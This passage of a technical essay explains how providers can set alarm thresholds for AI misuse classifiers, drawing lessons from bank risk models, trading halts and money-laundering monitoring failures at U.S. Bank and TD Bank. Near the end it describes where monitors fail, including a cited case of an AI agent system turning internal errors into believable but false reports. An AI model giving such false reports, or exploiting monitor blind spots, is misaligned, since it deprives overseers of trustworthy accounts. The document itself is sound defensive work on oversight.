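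They anticipate the objection that real losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution, and they answer that multiplying the probability by 10¹⁰⁰ would make no practical difference. This is correct, but heavy tails can raise the probability by a larger factor than that. Under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed example used earlier, a 25-standard-deviation loss happens about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extraordinary if losses on different days were independent.

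In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former options trader Nassim Taleb describes how at least two partners at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, tried to excuse the loss by calling it a "10 sigma" event. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler that may itself be wrong, where an absurd reading is better evidence about the ruler than about the table. The better conclusion is that the fund's model was wrong, and Bayes' rule shows how strongly the evidence supports it.

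Suppose an investor is 99.9999% sure that losses follow the normal distribution and gives the t-distribution the remaining one in a million. A loss of at least ten standard deviations has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the normal distribution and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the t-distribution. After one such loss, the investor's probability that the normal distribution is right should fall to about one in 28 trillion.

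A calm baseline probably explains only part of Goldman's figure. For a 25-standard-deviation loss to be a normal once-a-year event, the true standard deviation would have to be more than nine times the estimate. More likely, the data also lacked this type of event, in which many funds with similar holdings sold at once. Similarly, if a daily count of flags is 25 standard deviations above its mean, the baseline no longer describes the traffic, but the cause could still be a real attack, just as Goldman's losses were real.

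### Calibrating to a bad year

Alan Greenspan, former head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress after the crash that the data in risk models came from "a period of euphoria". Nocera quotes him as saying that models fitted to periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. Regulators soon adopted the idea of using data from periods of stress.

The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2011) describes the first version in its draft guidelines on *stressed value at risk* (stressed VaR). Trading losses in the crisis had been significantly higher than the minimum capital requirements, so banks had to calculate a second VaR in addition to the current one. They calculate it for their present portfolio, using market data from a continuous 12-month period of significant stress. They can't shorten the period to the worst few weeks or give some days more weight than others.

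Stressed VaR can be hard to calculate because a bank may hold products that did not exist in the last crisis. The later rule, in the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, addresses this by using a reduced set of *risk factors* that includes only those with long records. Risk factors are the prices, interest rates and other market variables that affect the portfolio.

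This rule also replaces VaR with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. But VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 2.91 standard deviations and VaR is 2.62.

The formula is

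ES = ES(reduced, stress) × max(1, ES(full, current) / ES(reduced, current))

Suppose a bank's expected shortfall, calculated from the last 12 months of data, is $12 million with all risk factors and $10 million with the reduced set. Applying the reduced set's movements from the worst 12-month period to today's holdings gives $40 million. The bank multiplies this by 1.2, the ratio of $12 million to $10 million, to get $48 million, which is four times the figure from recent data alone.

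The reduced set must produce at least 75% of the full current estimate, on average over the previous 12 weeks. Here it produces 83%. If the full estimate were only $9 million, perhaps because some omitted factors offset other risks, the ratio would be 0.9, but the formula would use 1 and give $40 million. The bank therefore gets no credit for offsets that appear only in the current data.

The rule also limits how much a bank can rely on correlations between markets. The bank calculates one figure that allows losses in different types of market to offset each other and a second that adds them up, then averages the two. If interest-rate and share-price risks are $30 million each but only $40 million together, the bank averages $40 million and $60 million to get $50 million. For risk factors without enough price data, the bank has to devise a stress scenario. If the supervisor accepts no scenario,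 the bank must use the maximum possible loss.

Stress calibration raises capital requirements, but the backtest of individual trading desks still uses VaR estimated from the most recent 12 months of data, so a sudden crisis will still cause exceptions. Using different periods for the two purposes makes sense, because a threshold high enough to cover the losses of 2008 would almost never detect a moderate change in an ordinary year.

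### Objections to using a past crisis

The choice of stress period can matter more than the statistics. The EBA calls it "the most material element determining the output of the model". Its draft let banks choose the period partly by judgement, though it preferred a systematic search. It also wanted banks to monitor new positions that sharply reduced stressed VaR, since traders could look for holdings that happened to do well in the chosen year.

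The later Basel rule gives banks less choice. A bank must use the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most, search back to at least 2007, and update the period at least quarterly. The bank still proposes the reduced set of risk factors, subject to its supervisor's approval.

The scaling ratio is less reliable because the bank measures it in current markets. In the example, the omitted risk factors add 20% to the reduced estimate. If they would double it in a crisis, the correct figure is $80 million instead of $48 million. So even a stress-calibrated threshold depends partly on a period that may be calm.

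A deeper objection is that the next crisis may not resemble any earlier one. Nocera describes a lecture in which Taleb asked why risk managers still measured risks against the crash of 1987, and called the habit "future-blindness". The simulated fund strategy in the previous section supports his point, since it hardly reacted to the crisis of August 1998 but lost heavily in August 2007. Jorion gives a similar explanation for American mortgage securities. Rating agencies used data from years of rising house prices to estimate how often borrowers would default together, so they greatly underestimated the risk of the securities that looked safest.

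A model can sometimes forecast a wider range than its recent data covers. Jorion cites a study by Löffler, who found that standard statistical models of US house prices would have forecast a range that included the actual fall. Jorion also cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks had the tools for meaningful stress tests but little reason to use them, because they expected governments to rescue them. On this view, better calibration would not have been enough. One partial remedy is a *reverse stress test*, in which a bank starts from a disaster, such as its own insolvency, and works out what could cause it. The cause doesn't have to appear in past data.

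### Trading halts with fixed limits

Stock exchanges enforce price thresholds automatically. In the United States, the price limits for each stock are based on its average price over the previous five minutes. In 2015, the limits for most large companies were 5% above and below that average, and twice as wide near the start and end of the trading day. If trading stayed at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchange paused it for five minutes.

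US share prices plunged when the market opened on 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so halts in some shares made funds harder to value. The price limits that triggered the halts were meant to stop isolated errors and sudden crashes in single shares, but a shock to the whole market set them off in hundreds of securities at once.

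China introduced a system of market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after less than half an hour. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the system that evening. It said the halts had a "magnet effect", meaning that investors hurried to sell before the next halt, but were not the main cause of the fall.

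How often an index falls by a fixed percentage depends on its volatility. If daily changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the index closes at least 5% down on about one day in 2,300. With a standard deviation of 3.5%, it does so on about one day in 13. The problem with the Chinese limits wasn't a lack of data from volatile days, because the index had fallen by more than 7% on several days in 2015. A provider that automatically suspends accounts or features when a metric passes a threshold should calculate how often this would have happened in its worst known period.

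### Where the comparison with AI monitoring fails

A bank sees market prices almost immediately and can calculate its loss every evening, so it knows which days' losses exceeded VaR, including days when the model predicted little risk. A provider of an AI model knows how many conversations its classifier flagged, but not how many did harm. Some harms appear weeks later, outside the provider's records, and others are never discovered.

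An exception also differs from a false alarm because every exception is a real loss, whereas a day with too many flags may turn out to be harmless.

A count of alarms is also less informative for a new service, which has less than the year of data that the Basel test uses. For shorter periods, the Basel guidance explains how to derive the zones from the same probabilities. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% and 28 independent days without real trouble, one to three alarms would be amber and four or more would be red. If the realised rate were 3%, the chance of reaching the red zone in those 28 days would be only about 1%, and the chance of no alarms at all would be 43%.

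Banks can also look back at prices from 2008, which are the same for every bank. Attacks on one AI model may not resemble those on another, and AI providers rarely publish daily counts.

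## Fraud and money-laundering alarms

A bank knows its trading losses by the evening, but it learns that a payment was criminal only if someone investigates it or a victim complains. Like AI providers, banks that look for fraud and money laundering can therefore count their false alarms but have to estimate how many crimes they miss.

### How banks monitor payments

US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its case against TD Bank describes how a large bank finds them. Software checks transactions against *scenarios*, which are rules describing patterns typical of money laundering, such as large cash deposits. The software raises an alert when a customer's transactions exceed a scenario's thresholds, such as a total amount over five days. An analyst reviews the alert and may file a suspicious activity report,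 which does not prove a crime, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

Fraud and money-laundering thresholds apply to customers and transactions, so they are more like a cutoff for single conversations than a threshold on a daily total. But they can also become outdated, and nobody normally reviews the activity below them.

### A quota for alerts at U.S. Bank

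In 2018 the parent company of U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, accepted a statement of facts from the Department of Justice about the bank's transaction monitoring. The bank began using a program called SearchSpace in April 2004. Each month, one part of the program scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every score above a set level of risk. The bank cut this quota from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it grew over that time. It also ran 22 separate rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most.

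An alert quota hides any increase in crime. Suppose 1,000 customers do something reportable each month and the quota is 500 alerts. Even if every alert is correct, the bank misses 500 of those customers. If the number of such customers doubles, the bank still sees 500 alerts but now misses 1,500 customers, three times as many as before.

The bank increasingly based its alert limits on staffing. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) also reports that if an account had triggered an alert in the previous 90 days, the rules could not raise a new one, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this restriction had suppressed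 about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The bank knew it was missing reportable cases because, from at least 2007, investigators reviewed samples of cases just below the thresholds. In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such cases had led to a report, that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue for reviewing more alerts. In November 2011 an employee reported that between 30% and 80% of the sampled cases had led to reports over the past year, depending on the rule. The Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives the range for all the sample reviews as more than 25% and up to 80%.

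Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had too few investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The minutes recorded a false reason: most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample of customers, fewer than half of whom had crossed it, and ignored the delay for those who had.

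A new officer ordered an end to the main quota later that year. In February 2013 the staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, set to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The caps on the separate rules stayed until 2014, when an examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, found evidence of the limits. The examiner had previously worked at the bank.

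The bank then had to re-examine old transactions, mostly from six-month periods. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth $719 million. According to FinCEN, 1,528 of the reports resulted from the limits on alerts. The others involved high-risk customers, cash services and money transfers that the bank had not monitored properly.

On 15 February 2018 prosecutors announced two felony charges and agreed to defer them for two years. The parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million for the OCC. The bank owed FinCEN another $70 million.

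### Estimating misses from a sample

U.S. Bank's test was a form of *below-threshold sampling*, which means reviewing a random sample of cases that raised no alarm to estimate what the threshold misses. If reviewers find x harmful cases in a sample of n, the estimated share is p = x/n. A common 95% confidence interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

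U.S. Bank's 17 reports from 47 cases give a p of 36% (the memo wrongly gave 26%), with an interval from 24% to 50%. Even at the lower end, investigators would have filed a report on about one in four of the additional cases. To estimate the number of misses, the bank would multiply p and the ends of its interval by the number of cases in the band it sampled. If that band had held 400 cases a month, the estimate would be 145 missed reports a month, with an interval from 96 to 202.

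The calculation assumes that the bank chose the 47 cases at random. A later test by an outside consultant gave a similar result. The consultant reviewed 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38% (interval 28% to 50%).

A sample from just below the threshold doesn't represent activity further down. U.S. Bank's cases came from within 10% of the threshold, where suspicious activity is likely to be most common. When the bank later re-examined old transactions more broadly, it filed only about nine reports per 100 new alerts. That rate is lower than the sample's, as expected, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later review also covered other failures.

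An AI provider would therefore need to sample from at least two score bands. Suppose its classifier leaves a million conversations a day unflagged, and 2,000 of them score just below the cutoff.

| Band | Conversations a day | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated misses a day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 130 to 300 |
| All lower scores | 998,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

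The first row alone shows that the cutoff may be too high. If the monitor correctly flags 300 harmful conversations a day, it catches at most about 60% of all harmful conversations. But most of the uncertainty is in the second row, and reducing its upper bound to 300 would take about 10,000 reviews. Reviewers' mistakes add to the error. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful conversations, the first row's estimate rises from 200 to 250.

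For a threshold on daily totals, the reviewers could randomly choose ten days without an alarm and read the flagged conversations from those days for signs of an organised attack. If they found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of alarm-free days with an attack would still be 26%. They would also miss any attack that the classifier hadn't flagged, so a provider needs to sample unflagged conversations as well.

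### Old rules and new payments at TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and commit money laundering. The settlement totaled $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The bank also accepted a federal monitor and a $434 billion cap on its US banks' assets (Axios, *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*, 2024).

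From at least 2014 to late 2022, TD Bank added no monitoring scenarios and made no substantive changes to the thresholds of existing ones, though the volume and type of its payments changed. It removed at least nine scenarios. Around 2011, it had switched off several others that covered large cash transactions by businesses. It intended to recalibrate and restore them, but they stayed off for about 11 years.

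The software also did not check most payments. After about 2011 it excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and several other types of payment. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the bank did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. Many of the unmonitored transactions carried little risk. Their average value was about $1,250, compared with roughly $5,000 for monitored transactions.

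TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how an old threshold can fail on a new product. The bank introduced Zelle in April 2017 but did not screen any Zelle payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so no customer could exceed the first threshold, and exceeding the second meant using over 90% of the monthly limit within five days. Zero alerts from these scenarios would therefore have been almost no evidence about the level of crime on Zelle.

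Outdated thresholds can also produce too many alerts. In 2019 a consultant told TD Bank that old settings were generating a large volume of alerts and making it harder to focus on high-risk customers. The bank also applied the same thresholds to every business account, from sole traders to Fortune 500 companies, so a threshold that suited one would have been badly wrong for the other.

Senior staff at TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank case. One executive told an oversight committee that TD Bank tested activity below each alert threshold and would consider lowering the threshold if enough of those cases deserved a report. But the bank had all but stopped such tests by the start of 2018, and over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 scenarios. Executives kept budgets flat, and the bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits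 rose by about 26%. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

### Late and selective labels in card fraud

TD Bank's employees had pointed out many of these gaps. Card-fraud monitors can go wrong even if a bank has enough staff and acts on their findings, because the bank's information about past fraud is late and incomplete.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online card payments in Europe, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. A model scores the payments, and investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards, up to 100 a day in the study. From these calls, the bank labels each payment as fraudulent or genuine, then uses the labels to retrain the model. For other payments, the bank waits for customers to dispute a charge, and labels a payment genuine if nobody disputes it within a set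 period, such as a month. A fraud that both the model and the customer miss is therefore labelled genuine, which trains the model to treat similar payments as genuine too.

Late labels and selective labels cause different errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if neither the model nor the true answer affects which labels arrive or when, an estimate of the model's performance is merely out of date. The estimate becomes biased if labels depend on the model's decisions or on whether the payment was fraudulent, and in card fraud they depend on both.

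Late fraud labels can make correct alerts look like false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) examined 20 accounts that a new detector had flagged but that were missing from the list of known fraudsters. An evaluation at the time would have counted them as false alarms. The platform later deactivated all 20, and its case notes were consistent with payment fraud.

Selective labels distort the choice of the next threshold. Suppose a bank investigates only payments that score above 80 out of 100, and finds fraud in 30% of those between 80 and 90 and in 70% of those above 90. These records show that raising the threshold to 90 would make alerts more accurate. They don't cover payments between 70 and 80, so they can't show whether lowering the threshold to 70 would catch more fraud. An operator who relies only on past alerts can therefore find reasons to raise a threshold but hardly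 ever to lower it. In card fraud, customers' complaints partly correct this, but they arrive weeks later.

The usual statistical remedy for a biased sample is to give more weight to the types of case it under-represents. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' labels, and it made the alerts less accurate. The model had selected payments because they looked fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the cases most useful for recognising fraud. The same method worked when they instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500. That sample was also unrepresentative, so the earlier failure was due to how the model had selected the cases.

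It worked better to train one model on investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then average their scores. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how this method handled change by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the jump from one month to the other, the share of fraudulent cards among those investigated fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model trained only on late labels.

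Their results also show how a calm month can mislead an operator. With a fixed number of cards to check each day, alerts were least accurate around October 2014, when fraud was rarest, and most accurate in February 2015, when it was most common. If investigators check 100 cards on a day when only 50 cards are fraudulent, half the alerts will be false even with a perfect model. An operator who raised the threshold after a quiet month because too many alerts were false would be mistaking a lack of fraud for a fault in the monitor.

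Random sampling below the threshold would reduce the selection bias, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it unrealistic because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine when each check leaves a riskier one undone. Five random checks a day, or 150 a month, would find about one fraud every three months at a fraud rate of 0.2%. That low yield is a good reason to take most of the sample from just below the threshold, where harmful cases are more common, but not to stop sampling.

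While waiting for labels, a bank can use the drift detectors described earlier to check whether incoming payments still look like the baseline. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. Fraudsters also sometimes retry old methods to see whether the bank still catches them, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). A rule that has raised no alerts for a year may therefore still be worth keeping.

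### When spending changed in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed ordinary spending within weeks. Visa's fraud-management guidance warned, without giving figures, that the share of false alarms would inevitably jump because many tools flag unusual spending and almost all spending had become unusual. FICO's *Is COVID-19 Leading to More Food Delivery Fraud?* reports that US card transactions on food-delivery services rose by 86% between January and July 2020 without a corresponding rise in fraud. If harmless flags grew at the same rate, a daily count of 100 would reach 186, above the limit of 130 in the running example.

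In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks operating in the UK about their machine-learning models, and about 35% said the pandemic had hurt the models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered all uses, including lending, and did not measure how much performance had fallen.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) measured a decline over a much longer period. They trained a standard model on a French bank's online card payments from 2018, then tested it without retraining on other payments from 2018 and on payments from 2020. For each test, they set the threshold so that the model flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds.

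| | Country A, 2018 | Country A, 2020 | Country B, 2018 | Country B, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a random fraud scores above a random genuine payment | 90% | 66% | 94% | 76% |

Because Thimonier and colleagues reset the threshold for 2020, an outdated threshold can't explain the fall. The model had become much worse at ranking frauds above genuine payments, and no threshold can correct that. An operator who responds to a rise in false alarms only by moving the threshold may miss this kind of failure.

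Methods that learn only what normal payments look like performed poorly from the start, even though they might seem better suited to new types of fraud. The best of them caught less than 2% of frauds in 2018. The performance of some of these methods changed less between the two years.

The pandemic was probably only one cause of the decline. The model was two years out of date by 2020, and the payments came from two datasets, one covering 2018 and 2019 and the other covering 2020 and 2021.

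### Which failures AI providers could repeat

A sample of 47 cases was enough to show that U.S. Bank's threshold was too high, and its staff understood the result. But the bank had too few investigators, and its managers had a reason to avoid further tests, because every result was evidence of work they weren't doing. An AI provider with a small review team could have the same reason to avoid testing, and a better formula for the threshold wouldn't remove it. Sampling is safer from such pressure if someone outside the review team sees the results and decides whether the sampling continues.

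Anyone could have found the calibration error in TD Bank's Zelle thresholds by comparing them with the payment limit. Employees noticed the gap and asked for a suitable monitoring scenario, but executives paused the project in late 2021. An AI provider could make the same mistake by applying thresholds designed for a chatbot to a new agent that sends far fewer but longer requests.

Late and selective labels are a worse statistical problem for AI providers than for card issuers. Cardholders read their statements and can dispute a charge, so many missed frauds come to light within weeks. But someone who loses money to a scam email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which conversation it came from.

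U.S. Bank could repair its mistake by re-examining transactions from months or years earlier because it still had the records. AI providers may not be able to do the same. A provider that keeps traffic for only 30 days, as Anthropic generally does for its most capable models, can recheck only about the last month of unflagged conversations, so it has to sample them before it deletes them.

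## Setting first thresholds when the records hold no bad period

A provider with 28 quiet days on record can still set thresholds, but it has to get most of the information from outside those days. The procedure below continues the running example, with a mean of 100 flags a day, a standard deviation of 10 and a three-sigma upper limit of 130. The figures for earlier launches, other traffic and costs are hypothetical.

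### Limits that need no baseline

Some events are so serious that a single case should trigger a review, such as a conversation in which the model gave usable help with a weapon that could kill many people. A provider can list these events before launch because the list depends on the harm, not the traffic.

A provider can also decide what rate of harm it will not accept. Suppose it sets a limit of 20 fraudulent conversations a day. Many flags are false, so reviewers read 30 randomly chosen flagged conversations each day to estimate the true number. If 100 conversations are flagged and six of the 30 are fraudulent, the estimate is 20 for that day, with a 95% interval of 10 to 37. After a week at the same rate (42 of 210), the interval narrows to 15 to 26 a day, so a weekly check makes more sense than a daily one.

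Such a limit can reveal misuse that was already present in the first month, which the sigma rule would treat as normal. It covers only fraud the classifier flags.

### What earlier launches can add

A provider that has launched models before can check its records to see how usage changed after the first month. The *gamma-Poisson model*, also known as the negative binomial, is a standard way to use such records. It assumes that the underlying rate of flags follows a gamma distribution and that, given that rate, the number of flags follows a Poisson distribution.

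The obvious approach is to average the old and new levels. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) does something similar for users with short histories, pulling each user's baseline towards that of the user's role. Suppose earlier launches averaged 150 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 50 between launches. The matching gamma distribution has a shape a of (150/50)² = 9 and a rate b of 9/150 = 0.06. After 28 days and 2,800 flags, the combined estimate is

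(a + flags)/(b + days) = 2,809/28.06 = 100.1

The earlier launches carry no more weight than 0.06 days of new data, so averaging hardly changes the estimate. The calm month's data are enough to estimate that month's level well, but they provide no information about later months.

Averaging does help with rare categories. Suppose weapons flags came once every 20 days in earlier launches (a = 1 and b = 20), and the new model has had none in 28 days. The estimate is then 1/48 a day instead of zero. The statistical model gives a 13% chance of at least one flag in the next week, 1.6% of at least two and 0.2% of at least three. An operator could therefore set a weekly threshold of three flags, although reviewing each one is still safer.

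For common categories, the operator should use earlier launches to estimate the spread of the counts, but not their mean. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (Menssen, Dammann and colleagues, 2024) gives the variance of a gamma-Poisson count with mean μ as μ + κμ², where κ measures how much the underlying rate varies. In the calm month, the variance equals the mean, so κ is zero. Suppose five earlier launches also had a κ near zero in their first month, but an average of 0.04 over the next five months. If the operator uses 0.04 with the new launch's mean of 100, the variance is 100 + 0.04 × 100² = 500, and the standard deviation is about 22.

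| | First 28 days only | With the spread of earlier launches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 22 |
| Threshold for about one false alarm in two years | 130 | 180 |
| Extra flags for an even chance of an alarm that day | 30 | 80 |

If later traffic resembles the earlier launches, the threshold of 130 will produce a false alarm about every 11 days. A threshold three of the larger standard deviations above the mean would be 167. Gamma-Poisson counts have a long upper tail and would exceed 167 on 0.4% of days, so the table gives 180 instead.

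Menssen and colleagues tested limits of this kind on simulated counts. Limits based on the plain Poisson distribution were meant to cover 95% of new values but covered as few as 58% when the counts were overdispersed. Gamma-Poisson limits adjusted for skew by simulation came close to 95% even with only five past groups. When events were very rare, the software often could not fit the gamma-Poisson model, and in the worst case it succeeded on only a quarter of the simulated datasets. A simpler model, which multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant, did not have this problem.

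The method assumes that past and future counts come from the same process, which Menssen and colleagues call a "strong, but necessary" assumption. Here, that means assuming the new model's later months will resemble those of the earlier launches. A provider releasing its first agent after several chatbots has little reason to believe that. Five launches also give only a rough estimate of κ. If κ ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 across them, the threshold could be anywhere from about 160 to 200.

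### Other traffic and longer records

A provider can also run its classifier on several collections of harmless conversations before anyone uses the new model. False-positive rates can differ greatly between collections. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a detector attached to Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model wrongly flagged 1.2% of legal questions, 13.7% of health questions and 22% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

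Suppose the classifier flags health questions four times as often as average traffic, and the operator thinks these questions could grow by an extra tenth of all conversations. The mean would rise to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130 flags, and three standard deviations above that is 164. The operator repeats this for each collection and keeps the highest result. This method assumes that the collections include the kinds of user who will arrive and that the operator has guessed their share correctly.

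Taking the highest result gives a looser threshold, which misses more misuse, as Karne's monitors did. But a threshold set on a single collection can flag many harmless prompts of other kinds. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a threshold set on harmless prompts with alarming words flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. If health questions come mainly through one product, a separate threshold for that product is better than a higher one for the whole service.

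The operator can calculate a *stress multiplier* from metrics with longer histories. For each older metric, the operator finds the harmless four-week period in which it varied most and divides that period's standard deviation by that of the metric's first month. If the largest ratio is 2.5, the threshold in the example becomes 100 + 2.5 × 30 = 175. This assumes that the new metric would react to stress about as strongly as the old ones, an assumption similar to that of the bank rule that scales up a reduced set of risk factors.

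If an attack caused the worst four weeks on record, a threshold set above those weeks would miss the next attack of the same size. The operator should therefore take the multiplier only from periods that reviewers found harmless, and use past attacks to test detection.

The three sources give estimates of 180, 164 and 175 flags a day. Because the sources partly measure the same variation, the operator should use the highest estimate instead of multiplying the adjustments together. On this evidence, harmless use could plausibly produce up to about 180 flags in a day.

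### Planting test cases

Operators can't tell from a calm month whether a threshold would catch real trouble, so they have to simulate it. Staff can write harmful conversations and send them through the live system, with a hidden label that keeps them out of the baseline. If the classifier flags 180 of 200, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. At that rate, a simulated attack of 90 such conversations a day would add about 80 daily flags.

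A monitor can raise an alarm during a simulated attack for some other reason, so Leong ran each test twice, with and without the change that the monitor was supposed to detect. The monitor raised an alarm in 91.5% of the runs with a change. It also raised one in 5.6% of the runs without a change, and leaving out those cases lowers the detection rate to the 87% given earlier.

Test cases modelled on past incidents can make a monitor look better than it is. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent system that sometimes turned internal errors into believable but false reports. Wu based the monitor's rules on past incidents and switched off each rule in turn to confirm that the monitor would then miss the incident behind it. The monitor caught all six test cases based on known patterns and none of the four based on new ones. With only four new-pattern cases,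 its true detection rate for new patterns could still be as high as 53%. Of 24 recorded incidents, 16 had left no trace in the text that the monitor reads.

Wu first ran the monitor in *shadow mode*, in which its alarms had no effect, and set the rules for judging it before looking at the results. The monitor then ran live for 12 observed days without an alarm. Wu did not treat this as success, and reported the share of correct alarms as undefined because there were no alarms to judge.

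### Calibrating on labelled examples

With labelled examples, an operator can set a cutoff for single conversations to meet a chosen error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a July workshop paper, compared simple and complex ways of doing this. A second model rates the safety of an answer while the first is still writing it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the rating falls below a cutoff λ. To keep false alarms at or below a rate ε on average, they choose the largest λ for which

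(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of calibration examples and R is the share of safe examples that the cutoff would flag. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε with a chosen level of confidence. Both were compared with two versions of a sequential test, which learns how ratings of good and bad answers usually develop and accumulates evidence at every step.

In one experiment on mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral-7B got 26% right. The strict single cutoff caught about as many wrong answers as the more cautious sequential test, but did so earlier, about halfway through the answer. The other sequential test caught the most wrong answers at low error targets, but on Mistral it exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at targets of 5% and 10%.

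The quality of the rating mattered more than the method. The monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful answers when the ratings came from a model trained for that task. They caught less than 80% on conversations in which testers had attacked a model, where the ratings came from the general-purpose Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the rating of the mathematics answers with the model's own confidence in its words, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%.

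They also show how to limit misses instead of false alarms by using only unsafe examples in the formula. Even if the cutoff catches all n unsafe examples, 1/(n + 1) must be at most the target miss rate ε, so a 5% rate needs at least 19 examples and a 1% rate needs 99. A calm month may contain none, which is another reason to plant test cases. Both guarantees hold only if later conversations come from the same distribution as the examples, so the study doesn't test a calm baseline.

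### Choosing the threshold by cost

An operator who can estimate costs doesn't have to pick an error rate by convention. If a case has probability p of being harmful, ignoring it costs p × C_miss on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

In an example in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an error that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior employee check a correct draft costs $0.42. Assuming that a review prevents the harm, it is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.83%.

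When harm is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so 0.9% of flags are correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found a milder effect. If 1% of messages were harmful, 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories where the service made any false flags.

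At the costs above, reviewing every flag would take about $4,200 a day and prevent $4,500 of harm, so it would barely pay. But the 0.9% is an average. Flags just above the classifier's cutoff are less likely to be correct than the highest-scoring ones, and many of them may be correct less than 0.83% of the time. A higher cutoff would then save money, unless the harm costs far more than $50.

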